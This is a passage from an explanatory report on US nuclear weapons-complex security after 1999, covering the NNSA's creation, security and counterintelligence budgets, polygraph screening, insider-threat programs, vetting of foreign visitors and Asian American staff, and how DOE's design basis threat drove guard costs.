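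Richardson had just created a DOE-wide security office under Eugene Habiger, a retired Air Force general whom the press called the security czar. The bills would have let the new agency set its own security, counterintelligence and safety policies, according to the Arms Control Association's *'Rudman Report' Adds Fuel to DOE Reorganization Fire*. Richardson objected that Habiger's office would then lose authority over the sites whose security it was meant to fix.

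Critics outside DOE also had doubts about the plan. Donald Kettl, a professor of public administration, told Congress that it could make matters worse because it did nothing to strengthen DOE's links with its field offices. Utt argued that it would weaken federal control over laboratories that already had too much freedom. When Richardson wanted to discipline three Los Alamos employees over the Lee investigation, he could only recommend it, because they worked for the University of California.

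Richardson accepted a semi-autonomous agency in July 1999, and the Senate voted 96 to 1 for one version. House and Senate negotiators then wrote a different version into the annual defense authorization bill. Senator Carl Levin said their version let the secretary give orders to the NNSA's administrator but not to its employees. Richardson considered recommending a veto but dropped the idea in late September.

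President Clinton signed the bill on October 5, 1999, but criticized the reorganization and told Richardson to act as head of the new agency until further notice. Richardson's plan for the NNSA, issued in January 2000, had some DOE officials "serve concurrently" in the same jobs at the NNSA, including jobs in security and counterintelligence. A special panel of the House Armed Services Committee concluded that this would break the law.

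About 2,000 DOE employees moved to the NNSA when it opened that March. Its first permanent administrator, General John Gordon, took office on June 28. The new agency began with much of the divided authority it was supposed to end. It got its own security and counterintelligence offices, but DOE kept its department-wide ones. The laboratories also kept their ties to DOE's field offices, which Rudman's panel had wanted to cut.

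### New money and relabelled money

DOE's spending on safeguards and security had fallen by about a third over the decade before the scandal, so restoring it would have required an increase of about 50%. Richardson's 1999 proposals included some new money, but the largest figure was existing spending under a new heading.

| Item | Earlier amount | Proposed in 1999 | Kind of money |
|---|---|---|---|
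| Counterintelligence | $7.6 million in 1998; $15.6 million in 1999 | $31.2 million for 2000 | New |
| Computer security | $2 million in the original request | $35 million | New, but Congress refused the increase |
| A single DOE security budget | Spread across many offices | About $800 million | Mostly existing |

The two increases would have totaled about $49 million, or 6% of the $800 million, if granted in full. Congress turned down the extra computer money in September 1999, the month it passed the NNSA act. One member explained that the negotiators wanted to see better management first. Habiger complained in December about the lack of funds, and Cox replied that Habiger had not sent Congress a detailed plan for spending them.

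The $800 million is also hard to compare with today's budget because Richardson's plan seems to have covered security across the whole department, not just its weapons work. The sum is only about 4% of DOE's full $18 billion budget. Measured against the roughly $6 billion that DOE's weapons-related work cost in 1999, it is 13%, more than twice security's present share.

Security spending moved from overhead to direct funding in the same period, so any rise in the official totals between 1999 and 2002 includes relabelled spending as well as real growth. Part of the growth in fiscal year 2002 must have been a response to the attacks of September 11, 2001, three weeks before that fiscal year began.

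Direct funding probably helped somewhat even where it added no money. Rudman's panel had found that weak control over the security budget let managers divert funds to other priorities. With a separate budget line, Congress could see how much it had provided for security, and managers would find it harder to spend the money on something else.

### The missing hard drives

On May 7, 2000, when the NNSA was just over two months old, staff at Los Alamos found that two hard drives, each about the size of a deck of cards, were missing from their vault. The drives belonged to the Nuclear Emergency Search Team, which finds and disables nuclear devices, and held information that could help someone build a bomb. The laboratory's director did not hear about the loss until June 1. On June 16 the drives turned up behind a photocopier, outside the vault but inside the secure area.

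Richardson asked Howard Baker, a former Republican senator, and Lee Hamilton, a former Democratic congressman, to review what had gone wrong. In *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation*, Baker and Hamilton (2000) could not say whether someone had stolen the drives or misplaced them. The drives may have been missing since January.

DOE's rules were thorough, perhaps too thorough, but people had not followed them. Staff should have reported the loss of the drives within eight hours. Some employees argued that the drives were not missing until the laboratory had checked whether another site had borrowed them, but managers rejected that excuse.

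Nobody was clearly in charge of the team's security. Some DOE officials thought Los Alamos was responsible, while managers at Los Alamos thought DOE was, especially now that it had a security czar. The University of California was responsible under its contract, but the former chair of its advisory committee on the laboratories did not know this. Baker and Hamilton concluded that the czar's office had been given responsibility without authority. They wanted the NNSA's administrator to have both, with a clear line of command down to each employee.

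They also warned that security measures could damage the science they were meant to protect. FBI agents had questioned staff and sealed off offices, and some employees had taken out second mortgages to pay lawyers. People who feared prosecution were less likely to admit mistakes, so managers would learn of fewer lapses. Some new rules made work nearly impossible. Employees could no longer run certain programs that took longer than the time between bathroom breaks.

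The evidence for this damage is mostly testimony. Baker and Hamilton interviewed dozens of people and held two group discussions at Los Alamos in August 2000, when emotions were high. One employee claimed that the emphasis on punishment had cost the laboratory half of its computing scientists in three years. That figure would need checking against personnel records. The point about reporting is still convincing, because punishing every honest mistake gives people a reason to hide their mistakes.

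Baker and Hamilton recommended encrypting the disks, marking them with bar codes and making people sign them in and out of the vault. They argued that a large collection of secrets on one small drive needs more protection than any single document on it. They also wanted DOE to drop its "zero tolerance" policy for security errors and consult the scientists before writing new rules. They called for more money or a better division of existing funds, but several of their proposals were cheap.

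### The 2014 verdict on the reorganization

Congress later asked another panel to judge how well the arrangement had worked. Its leaders were Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral who had commanded US nuclear forces. The panel reported in 2014 that the reform, at least as the government had carried it out, had failed to give the country the effective nuclear organization that Congress intended.

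Their proposal would have undone much of the 1999 law by replacing the NNSA with an office of nuclear security inside DOE, under a secretary who understood nuclear weapons. Both men defended it at a House hearing covered in Tabirian (2016), *Lawmakers Revisit Advisory Panel Recommendation to Integrate NNSA Into DOE*. Augustine called a fully independent agency a "very inferior second-best option".

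Mies said that most of the problems were "cultural, not organizational", yet proposed another reorganization. Rudman's panel had also blamed the culture and recommended reorganizing. Mies complained more specifically that federal staff spent so much effort grading contractors for their annual fees that compliance with the contract mattered more than the work itself. Mies proposed fixed fees instead.

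The two lawmakers who led the hearing, a Republican and a Democrat, agreed that the structure was not working, but Congress kept it. The National Academies found some improvement by 2020, which is probably the best evidence against the panel's view, but that study covered management in general and doesn't show whether the 1999 law made nuclear secrets safer.

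## Counterintelligence and the vetting of staff and visitors

Guards and fences keep out intruders but do little against a spy on the staff, who has a badge and a good reason to be in the building. Counterintelligence officers at the weapons laboratories are responsible for finding such spies. They study which secrets foreign services want, brief scientists on the risks, question them about foreign contacts and help the FBI investigate suspects. Vetting determines whom a laboratory trusts initially and whether it should go on trusting them.

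On a trip to China in January 1985, the scientist Peter Lee told Chinese weapons scientists classified details of his work at Los Alamos, where he had used lasers to simulate thermonuclear explosions. Bag searches at the laboratory gate would not have prevented this, because he disclosed the information in conversation. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FBI began investigating in 1990 and Lee confessed in December 1997. He received a year in a halfway house, partly because DOE had declassified the laser information in 1993.

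### Presidential Decision Directive 61

DOE had run a counterintelligence program since 1988, but always as a small part of some other office. An FBI official who spent 10 months at DOE in 1988 and 1989 could not get access to the managers above the counterintelligence division, according to a chronology kept by the Federation of American Scientists.

President Clinton tried to fix counterintelligence at the Department of Energy (DOE) in February 1998 with Presidential Decision Directive 61. A summary by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, *Presidential Decision Directive No. 61*, sets out its terms. Clinton split counterintelligence and foreign intelligence into separate offices, each reporting directly to the energy secretary, and required a senior FBI executive to run the counterintelligence office. Laboratory directors became answerable to the secretary for counterintelligence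 at their sites, and DOE had to write performance measures for it into their contracts. Clinton also ordered yearly inspections and a headquarters office for foreign visits.

Edward Curran, a senior FBI official, took charge that spring. Within 90 days his office had made 46 recommendations, most of them meant to centralize the program. Energy Secretary Bill Richardson endorsed them in November. In February 1999, a year after the directive, he received a plan for carrying them out, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee (1999).

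Rudman's panel blamed DOE officials for the delay. Its members wrote that they had never seen such "bureaucratic insolence" toward a president's order on security. DOE's change of secretaries in the summer of 1998 explains some of the delay, but the delay continued under the new secretary, Richardson. When DOE's inspector general checked in 1999, 18 of the plan's recommendations were still open.

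Paul Redmond, a former head of counterintelligence at the CIA, led a review for Congress. The resulting *Report of the Redmond Panel* (House Intelligence Committee, 2000) found that DOE counted a measure as "implemented" once it had issued the instruction. For example, DOE claimed that laboratory officers were contacting every employee who had met foreign nationals from sensitive countries. The officers knew about the recommendation but had not yet carried it out.

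Redmond's team judged that DOE had improved most at finding spies on the staff, and it praised the new inspection teams of retired FBI, CIA and military intelligence officers. But it said DOE's training to make ordinary staff aware of spying had "failed dismally".

### How much money reached the counterintelligence officers

Before 1997, each site paid for counterintelligence out of its own overhead and spent very little. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) counted the counterintelligence staff at eight sites and found that Los Alamos had the equivalent of 1.1 full-time employees in fiscal year 1996, when the FBI was already looking for the source of the W88 leak.

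Congress provided an extra $5 million for counterintelligence in 1997, and GAO's *Department of Energy* (1997) traces what happened to it. DOE sent $3.74 million to the eight sites and kept the rest for studies. Five sites then cut their own spending on counterintelligence, Livermore by 77%. Overhead charges took another $1.4 million. The eight programs had only $1.6 million more than the year before, but this was still enough to plan an increase in staff from 15 full-time equivalents to about 30.

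The larger increases came after Clinton's directive. The figures for 1998 onward come from the Department of Energy's *Counterintelligence Executive Budget Summary* for fiscal year 2000 and the department's summary for fiscal year 2001.

| Fiscal year | Millions of dollars | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1.4 | Eight sites |
| 1997 | 3.0 | The same eight sites, after overhead charges |
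| 1998 | 7.6 | DOE's counterintelligence budget |
| 1999 | 22.5 | The same, including $6.9 million added during the year |
| 2000 | 37.4 | The same |
| 2001, request | 45.2 | The same |

The counterintelligence budget grew almost fivefold between 1998 and 2000. DOE wanted $31.2 million for 2000 and had planned to take $12.6 million of it from its other defense programs, but Congress gave the office more than the full $31.2 million directly.

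Later figures are harder to compare because each covers something different. In 2008 the FBI had 21 agents on loan to counterintelligence posts at DOE. In 2009 DOE had 19 counterintelligence field offices, and by 2024 it had nearly 30 offices for intelligence and counterintelligence together.

The government now classifies the office's budget, so its funding can't be traced to the present. Congress funds the office through the National Intelligence Program, which pays for the main US intelligence agencies. The published total for Defense Nuclear Security therefore leaves out an unknown sum. For scale, the $45.2 million that DOE requested for 2001 would equal 3.5% of the NNSA's 2027 security request.

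### Two offices, then one

The 1999 law that created the NNSA also split up the counterintelligence program, less than two years after Clinton had centralized it. DOE's office wrote policy for the whole department and carried it out at sites outside the weapons complex, while a second office, inside the NNSA, carried it out at the weapons sites. Curran expected to lose his authority over the counterintelligence staff at the laboratories.

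*Intelligence Reform at the Department of Energy* (Cumming, 2009) describes the daily problems the arrangement caused. Field staff received contradictory instructions, and sensitive information about investigations went to the wrong people. DOE officials suspected the NNSA of making its own policy, and NNSA officials replied that DOE had failed to produce an adequate one. In 2003 the government's national counterintelligence office recommended a merger, and the directors of the CIA and FBI agreed.

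Defenders of the NNSA office thought the laboratories needed dedicated counterintelligence staff, and they blamed the problems on managers who would not cooperate. The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a single counterintelligence office under the NNSA, but the House committee objected.

In 2006 Congress reluctantly abolished the NNSA's counterintelligence office and moved its staff to DOE. The law would have revived the office in 2010, but DOE still had a single counterintelligence office in 2024. DOE also merged counterintelligence with foreign intelligence in 2006, which undid the separation that Clinton had ordered. DOE argued that officers could protect foreign services' targets better if they knew what those targets were. Critics feared that counterintelligence would become subordinate to intelligence again.

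One of those critics, Terry Turchie, who ran counterintelligence at Livermore until 2007, warned Congress that the merger had greatly increased the laboratories' exposure to foreign spies. Stanley Borgia, the most senior FBI agent on loan to DOE, told a House committee that Turchie was wrong, according to Physics Today's *DOE officials detail security concerns at labs*. Much of this debate relies on claims by officials who had worked in one office or the other. But both sides told Cumming they preferred a single chain of command, so the case against two offices seems stronger than the case for combining counterintelligence with intelligence.

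DOE's Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence now handles counterintelligence. Its director reports to the energy secretary, who needs the agreement of the director of national intelligence to make the appointment. Congress created the NNSA largely because of a spy scandal, but the agency no longer has its own counterintelligence office. It has only a liaison relationship with DOE's office, as the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy's Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence (OICI)* (2024) explains.

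### Clearances and the Human Reliability Program

Vetting starts with a clearance, and DOE grants two main kinds, Q for the most sensitive nuclear secrets and L for less sensitive ones. A Q clearance requires a much deeper background investigation. Redmond's team heard complaints that L clearances let in people who had passed only a cursory check and had no need for secrets. In the 1990s DOE had also redesigned its badges so that colleagues could no longer easily tell who held which clearance.

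People change after they are hired, so the government investigates them again. For decades it repeated these investigations at fixed intervals, usually every five years for a Q clearance. It has been replacing them with continuous vetting, in which computers check criminal, financial and other records. These checks should reveal a sudden debt or an arrest within days or weeks.

In 2000 two DOE field offices were refusing to share information from personnel files with counterintelligence officers, and did not even tell them when an employee lost a clearance. Redmond pointed out that in many espionage cases different people had each noticed something odd about the spy, but nobody had combined these observations until afterward.

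A smaller group, including people who work with nuclear explosives or Category I material, faces closer scrutiny under the Human Reliability Program, which replaced two older programs in 2004. Every year a supervisor, medical staff and security officials review each member, who must also take random drug and alcohol tests. A worker whose behavior causes concern can lose access immediately, before anyone proves misconduct. The program screens for unreliability as well as disloyalty because a drunk or severely distressed person with access to a warhead could be dangerous even without ties to a foreign power.

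### The polygraph and its false alarms

A polygraph records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while someone answers questions. DOE had long used polygraphs to investigate particular incidents, but in March 1999 it began using them to screen employees who were not under suspicion, starting with about 800 people in high-risk programs. Congress extended the requirement to about 13,000 people that autumn and widened it again in 2000, over protests from laboratory scientists.

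DOE also paid the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, to review the science of polygraph testing. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) covers 57 studies, all of them about specific incidents, typically mock crimes. The test did much better than chance in these cases. Screening is harder because the questions are vague. "Did you take the file home yesterday?" has a clear answer, but an honest employee may not know whether some old conversation counts as revealing a secret.

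The larger problem is that spies are rare. The council considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and assumed a test more accurate than the research supports. An examiner can set a low threshold for failing, to catch most spies, or a high one, to spare most loyal staff.

| Threshold | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal staff who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
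| High | 2 | 8 | 39 |

With the low threshold, for every spy who failed, investigators would also have to look into 199 people who were not spies, without a better test to tell them apart. With the high threshold, only 41 people would fail, but 8 of the 10 spies would pass and might come under less suspicion than before. The council advised federal agencies not to rely on polygraph screening. Stephen Fienberg, who chaired its committee, called the polygraph a "blunt instrument" in the National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002).

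The American Polygraph Association disagreed, citing 80 research projects that put accuracy between 80% and 98%. A test that judged both spies and loyal staff correctly 90% of the time would catch nine spies among the same 10,000 employees and wrongly flag 999 loyal people. At 98%, it would catch nearly all the spies and wrongly flag about 200 people, which might be manageable. But most of the association's evidence also comes from specific incidents, and a trained spy may know how to disguise the physical signs.

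A stronger argument for the polygraph is that people who believe it works may confess, or never apply for the job. The council accepted that screening probably has some value of this kind. But managers who believe the polygraph works can become careless about other checks.

DOE at first chose to keep its polygraph program. In April 2003 Secretary Spencer Abraham said that DOE used the test only to trigger further investigation, which was consistent with the National Research Council's advice. Senators Pete Domenici and Jeff Bingaman of New Mexico, home to Los Alamos and Sandia, objected. By September DOE's deputy secretary recommended mandatory tests for about 4,500 people, whereas the existing approach might have covered more than 20,000. The Department of Energy's *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2005) formally replaced Abraham's plan.

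In October 2006 DOE began requiring a specific cause for polygraph screening, but it counted selection for a random counterintelligence evaluation as a cause. The program became much smaller, though DOE still tested some people it had no reason to suspect. According to *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (Cumming, 2007), DOE expected to test between 2,000 and 2,500 people in 2006 and 2007.

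### Monitoring for insider threats

Since 2014 DOE has had an Insider Threat Program, which is supposed to bring together what different offices know about a person. Each site has a working group drawn from counterintelligence, cybersecurity, personnel security and physical security. The groups send reports to a central Analysis and Referral Center, which also uses records of computer account activity. The center refers worrying cases to whoever should investigate. The program is a sensible answer to the problem Redmond described in 2000, but for years it did not work properly.

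The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Department of Energy's Insider Threat Analysis and Referral Center* (2023) found that DOE did not really have a single center. Some local groups kept their information to themselves, partly because contractors feared losing their contracts, according to the center's director. The senior official in charge of the program could not see the center's referrals and lacked the clearance to enter the intelligence offices where the center worked. Nobody had sent the energy secretary the required annual reports for 2018, 2019 or 2020.

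Two months later, GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2023) reported that DOE still had not put seven required measures in place. Independent reviewers had given DOE nearly 50 findings and recommendations, but it did not formally track its responses. According to Defense One (2023), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had identified four of the seven gaps, and DOE inspectors had identified the other three. DOE's budget included no dedicated money for the program at the contractor-run weapons sites.

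The scale of the threat is unclear. At least 250 unclassified security incidents in 2017 were related to insider threats, according to International Business Times' *US Nuclear Secrets Vulnerable To Leak, Spies And 'Insider Threats'*. Insider threats include careless employees as well as malicious ones, so the figure is not a count of spies.

In December 2024 DOE rewrote the program's rules, made the center report to the program's senior official and gave the local groups 14 specific duties in place of four vague ones. By May 2026 GAO had closed five of its seven recommendations, but DOE still had to finish a system for tracking reviewers' findings and work out how much money and staff the program needs. GAO closed four of the five based on the new rules, and another audit would have to check whether contractors now report problems that might embarrass them.

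### Foreign visitors and researchers

The laboratories want foreign visitors because their scientists need to work with the best people in their fields. Between 1988 and the mid-1990s, the number of visitors from countries that DOE considers sensitive rose from 500 to more than 1,600. DOE's counterintelligence budget fell during the same period, and background checks on foreign visitors to Los Alamos and Sandia stopped in 1994, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Preventing Nuclear Espionage* (1999).

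After the W88 scandal, DOE temporarily suspended the visits. Redmond's team thought this "shock therapy" had worked, because laboratory managers had begun to involve counterintelligence officers in approving visitors. Rudman's panel wanted the program to continue with more attention to security.

Laboratories have to vet the equipment visitors bring as well as the visitors themselves. While Samuel Bodman was energy secretary, from 2005 to 2009, DOE's inspector general looked into foreign researchers' laptops at one NNSA laboratory. Lobsenz reported in *Defense Daily* that the laboratory's counterintelligence officers worried the researchers could get into its internal network and download data.

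The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 bars citizens and agents of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of the weapons laboratories and production plants, unless DOE grants a waiver. A rule based on nationality costs little to enforce, but it keeps out harmless scientists along with dangerous ones and does nothing about people already on the staff. In 2020 Turab Lookman, a scientist at Los Alamos, pleaded guilty to lying to a counterintelligence officer about his dealings with a Chinese government recruitment program. The court gave him probation and a $75,000 fine.

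### Whether vetting has been fair to Asian American staff

Many Asian American scientists believed that they were suspected because of their ancestry, and the record gives some support for that belief. The suspects in the first three publicly known cases of Chinese spying at the weapons laboratories were all Taiwan-born Americans. Only one, Peter Lee, admitted passing on secrets. Another, reportedly Gwo-Bao Min of Livermore, lost his job after a two-year investigation but was never charged. The third was Wen Ho Lee, and the FBI later reportedly decided that it had focused too narrowly on him.

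The National Research Council cited evidence that truthful members of stigmatized groups can show the same physical reactions during a polygraph test as people who are lying. An employee who expects suspicion because of his background might fail polygraph screening for that reason alone.

The laboratories probably lost some good scientists as a result. In 2000 Asian American academics called for a boycott of laboratory jobs, and the council warned that false accusations, or the fear of them, could drive skilled people away. The number who left or never applied is much harder to estimate, since hiring also depends on pay, the wider job market and the number of US citizens with the right training.

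China did obtain secrets by spying, Peter Lee did confess, and Wen Ho Lee did copy files he should not have. The usual defense of investigators, that they were following China's behavior, therefore has some basis. These facts justify asking hard questions about anyone's unreported contacts with Chinese weapons scientists, but not treating Chinese ancestry as a warning sign.

Relying on ancestry can also cause investigators to miss people. William Cleveland, the FBI agent who led the investigation of Min in the 1980s, later worked for about a decade in Livermore's counterintelligence office, which was responsible for noticing staff relationships with suspected foreign agents. In 2003 the press reported that he had had a relationship with Katrina Leung, an FBI informant whom the bureau suspected of also working for China. Livermore suspended his clearance, and he resigned. Prosecutors never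 charged him, and the laboratory said the FBI had given it no information that any of its secrets had been compromised.

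## How the assumed attacker sets the cost of physical protection

The cost of guarding a weapons site depends on an assumption about who might attack it. DOE sets out that assumption in its classified design basis threat. If DOE assumes a larger group, the sites need more guards, stronger barriers or earlier warning. DOE issued four new versions between 2003 and 2008, and some of its officials called the first the largest threat the department could afford.

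### From the threat description to the guards

The process traditionally begins with the Postulated Threat, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency and the security offices of several departments, including DOE, estimate how many terrorists might attack a nuclear weapons site and what they would want. DOE then writes its own version, which also includes criminals, violent activists, disgruntled employees and spies. Terrorists are usually the hardest to defeat, and DOE routinely assumes they have help from an insider. A second classified document lists their possible weapons and tactics.

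DOE next decides what the guards have to prevent. As GAO explains, there are three standards:

- Denial of access: guards must stop the attackers before they can touch the material. DOE may require this where terrorists could build and set off a crude bomb on the spot.
- Denial of task: the attackers may reach a weapon, but guards must stop them before they can finish what they came to do, such as stealing it.
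- Containment with recapture: the attackers may get hold of nuclear material, but guards must keep them inside the facility and take it back.

The choice of protection standard can affect cost as much as the number of attackers does. In October 2001 the energy secretary ordered all sites to plan for denial of access. Some sites that had relied on weaker standards estimated that full denial would cost them between $30 million and $200 million. The sites never fully carried out the order, partly because of the cost and partly because they disagreed about what "denial" meant.

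Each site then carries out a vulnerability assessment. Analysts work out the routes an attacker could take and compare the time the attackers need after the first alarm with the time the guards need to reach them. The delay from fences, doors and vaults helps only after an alarm has gone off, because until then no guards are on their way. DOE expects an attack to be over before police or soldiers could arrive, so the site's own force has to defeat the attackers.

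Analysts test the plan with computer simulations, mock attacks and advice from experts such as US Special Forces. The site's security plan records the results and how much risk DOE will accept. If an assessment finds a high risk, officials must tell the energy secretary or deputy secretary within 24 hours. The site may have to post extra guards or stop some of its work until it fixes the problem.

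### The formulas for effectiveness and risk

The standard public method reduces all this to two formulas:

System effectiveness = probability of interruption × probability of neutralization

Risk = likelihood of attack × (1 − system effectiveness) × consequence

Interruption means that the guards arrive before the attackers finish, and neutralization means that the guards then kill them, capture them or make them give up. DOE keeps secret which values it counts as high, medium and low risk. It replaced its earlier risk equation after critics challenged it on technical grounds. Since 2006, according to GAO, DOE has assessed the chances of detection and neutralization at each layer of a site's defenses.

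Here is an example with invented numbers. Attackers who reach a site's outer fence need another eight minutes to get into a vault. Guards can reach the vault in five minutes, so they arrive in time if the alarm works, which it does 90% of the time. They win 80% of the fights. Effectiveness is therefore 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which leaves a 28% chance that an attack succeeds. If there is a 1% chance of an attack each year and a successful one would do $50 billion of damage, the risk is 0.01 × 0.28 × $50 billion, or $140 million a year.

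If DOE assumes a larger group of attackers and the guards' chance of winning drops to 50%, effectiveness falls to 0.45 and the risk rises to $275 million a year, although nothing at the site has changed. Perfect alarms would raise effectiveness only to 0.50. To get back to 0.72, the guards have to win more often, which requires more guards, better weapons or stronger positions.

The likelihood of attack is the least reliable number in the calculation because there is so little experience to base it on. Analysts often set it to 1 and estimate how well the site would perform if attacked. In the example, the larger group would still nearly double the risk. The increase might be even greater at a real site, because a larger group could also get through the barriers faster and leave the guards less time to respond.

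### What a guard post costs

Staffing one guard post around the clock for a year takes 8,760 hours. If each officer works 1,800 hours after leave and training, the post requires about 4.9 officers. The Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities* request for 2027 includes $689.1 million for protective forces and lists more than 2,200 officers, or at most about $313,000 per officer. At that rate, one post costs roughly $1.5 million a year.

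This is only an illustration, because the $689.1 million also covers equipment and buildings, and a site could add one post without building another shooting range. Wages are probably well under half of the $313,000. GAO reported that the highest rate for ordinary guards at the main nuclear material sites in 2008 was $26.11 an hour, at Los Alamos. At that rate, 1,800 hours would come to about $47,000.

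Even so, a modest change in the assumed attacker can be expensive. Ten more posts at each of the four sites where NNSA guards protect weapons-usable material would cost about $61 million a year, roughly the increase that the NNSA wants for security in 2027. A vault door is mostly a one-time expense, but a site pays for a post every year, which would come to about $30 million per post over 20 years at the 2027 rate.

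The size of the area a site must protect affects the cost of protection less than one might expect. GAO's figures for 2008 cover the six DOE sites that expected to keep Category I material, including two that the NNSA did not run.

| Site | Guards, 2008 | Protected area holding nuclear material (acres) |
|---|---|---|
| Pantex | 533 | 389 |
| Y-12 | 509 | 154 |
| Savannah River | 490 | 16 |
| Los Alamos | 350 | 45 |
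| Nevada | 234 | 17 |
| Idaho National Laboratory | 223 | 9 |

Savannah River had nearly as many guards as Pantex for a protected area one twenty-fourth the size. Some of Savannah River's guards had other duties, such as policing the public roads that cross the site. But even a small vault needs enough guards to defeat the entire assumed attacking force, which is one reason to move nuclear material to fewer places.

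### Overtime after September 11

Within hours of the September 11, 2001, attacks, DOE's sites went to a higher state of alert. They added nearly 30 security measures, including more vehicle searches, badge checks and guards on duty. The sites' estimates of the unplanned cost ranged from $18,000 to nearly $200,000 a week per site, mostly for overtime. At the top of that range, a site would spend about $10 million a year.

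Overtime was the quickest way to fill the posts, because new guards needed training and security clearances. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General reported in June 2003 that, to speed up the process, the NNSA had allowed sites to arm guards who held only the lower-level L clearance. The Inspector General also found in that audit that long hours were causing fatigue and making guards harder to keep. Sites were also cutting back on training and mock attacks.

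The overtime continued after the first emergency passed. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *The National Nuclear Security Administration's Implementation of the 2003 Design Basis Threat* (2005) gives overtime rates for fiscal year 2004 of 42% at Sandia, 39% at Nevada, 28% at Y-12 and 17% at Pantex. Department officials agreed that this much overtime was too expensive to continue indefinitely.

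More guards at the gates may have deterred attackers, but most sites did not test the extra measures with the simulations and mock attacks they used for their normal defenses. GAO concluded that DOE could not be sure the measures made the sites safer. The extra measures also left less money for other defenses, and one site had to delay buying weapons that could stop armored vehicles.

### Five versions of the threat

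DOE realized almost immediately after September 11, 2001 that its 1999 threat description was out of date, but it took 21 months, until May 2003, to replace it. The intelligence agencies finished their new estimate in January 2003, nine months late. DOE also followed its usual policymaking procedure, which typically allowed 60 days for comments on a draft and another 60 for settling disagreements. Until the replacement was issued, the sites officially had to defend only against the attackers described in 1999.

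This table shows what official reports disclose about each version. A dash means that those reports give no estimate.

| Version | Assumed attackers | Deadline | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | A relatively small group, the same for all Category I sites | Already in force in 2001 | – |
| May 2003 | A larger group, with the most attackers at sites holding complete weapons | End of fiscal year 2006 | $203 million at NNSA sites for 2004 and 2005 |
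| October 2004 | Significantly larger again | October 2008 | $384 million to $584 million at five DOE sites outside the NNSA |
| November 2005 | Details still classified | 2008 | – |
| August 2008, called Graded Security Protection | Generally fewer and less capable than in 2005 | None | – |

The 2003 version also told sites to prepare for chemical, biological and radiological sabotage, but its standards were weak. Sites had to protect chemicals to "industry standards", which GAO had already reported did not exist. DOE judged radiological sabotage by the immediate radiation dose, although scattering plutonium at one NNSA site might eventually cause thousands of cancer deaths.

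The sites had trouble meeting the 2006 deadline. They needed $203 million in the first two years and received $141 million, some of it late in the year. In February 2005 the NNSA halved its target for that year, which left about 87% of the work for the final year.

The deadline also led the sites to rely more on hiring guards. Although Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham had wanted permanent improvements and new technology, guards and their equipment made up 68% to 92% of planned costs at three of the five sites that the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General visited. Staff said they had too little time for the safety reviews, training and procedures that new equipment required. One site that had started planning earlier found technology that could cut its hiring of guards by roughly half and save about $15 million a year. Guards may always be the largest expense, but a short deadline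 probably makes their share larger than it needs to be.

In October 2004, after criticism from GAO and Congress and a new review of the intelligence, DOE raised the assumed threat again. According to GAO, security officials at the five sites outside the NNSA thought meeting it might cost an extra $384 million to $584 million over several years. The five sites' entire security request for 2006 was a little over $300 million.

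A 2004 review found that DOE's guards were better prepared to keep order at an industrial site than to fight a paramilitary force. DOE began to train them in small units, as an army would, and required new recruits to run a mile in eight and a half minutes.

Older guards worried that they would fail the new tests before they could retire. They could move to unarmed jobs, but the six sites in GAO's table had only 110 of these, less than 5% of the force. These concerns contributed to a 44-day strike by guards at Pantex in 2007. Better pensions might have reassured them, but the department was trying to limit its pension costs.

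The 2005 version kept the 2008 deadline, but DOE told Congress in 2006 that six sites would meet it and five would not. GAO then found that one of the six, Oak Ridge National Laboratory, would also be late. GAO expected Idaho National Laboratory to finish in 2013, four years later than DOE had estimated, according to *U.S. Energy Department lags in meeting deadlines for securing nuclear sites* (2007), a news story reposted by LANL: The Rest of the Story.

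DOE changed the policy before the deadline arrived. The 2008 version had no deadline, and while sites studied it, they only had to keep meeting the 2003 standard, the first that DOE had set after September 11. DOE had told Congress in 2007 that every site could meet the 2003 standard, and GAO found that inspections mostly supported the claim. Only one site had implemented the 2005 version, and after five years of revisions, most of the complex was still working to the 2003 standard.

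The changes still cost a great deal. Funding for guards and physical security systems grew by almost 60% after inflation between fiscal years 2001 and 2008, to $862 million. Part of that growth may have been costs that sites previously paid from overhead.

DOE has since returned to the name "design basis threat." The threat document's contents are still classified, so outsiders can't tell whether the attackers DOE assumes today are more or less dangerous than those it assumed in 2008.

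### Whether intelligence or money set the threat

Officials at all levels of DOE told GAO that concern over resources had played a large role in shaping the 2003 version, and some called it the "funding basis threat". After September 11, an NNSA task force had listed more than 80 security projects costing over $2 billion in total. A DOE analysis of earlier versions also found signs that budgets and politics had affected the assumed number of attackers.

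At sites that held complete weapons, DOE planned for a number of attackers near the bottom of the range in the intelligence estimate. At its other Category I sites, it planned for far fewer attackers than the estimate suggested, about the same number as in the early 1980s.

DOE's security office gave three reasons for the difference. One was that the estimate applied only to complete weapons, but it also covered nuclear material. Another was that the estimate described the worst case anywhere in the world over ten years, while DOE needed the most credible threat inside the United States over five. This is a better argument, since terrorists would probably find it harder to organize a large attack in the United States. But the intelligence agencies had made that distinction in 1998 and dropped it after September 11.

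DOE's third reason was that the estimate was only a guide. The text of the estimate supports this, but DOE had used the exact number from the previous estimate when it wrote the 1999 version. The agencies that wrote the estimate had also argued about the resources needed to meet the threat, as well as about its size, so the estimate wasn't purely a judgment about terrorists.

The evidence on the later versions is weaker. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, said that DOE weakened the 2004 standard after seeing how much the improvements would cost. POGO's *In the Midst of Nuclear Weapons Site Security Test Failures* repeats a nickname for the 2005 version, the "Dollar-Based Threat". According to POGO, DOE lowered the threat at most sites but kept the 2004 level for Pantex and for weapons being moved by road. Much of POGO's information came from sources who discussed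 classified documents, so the account is hard to check.

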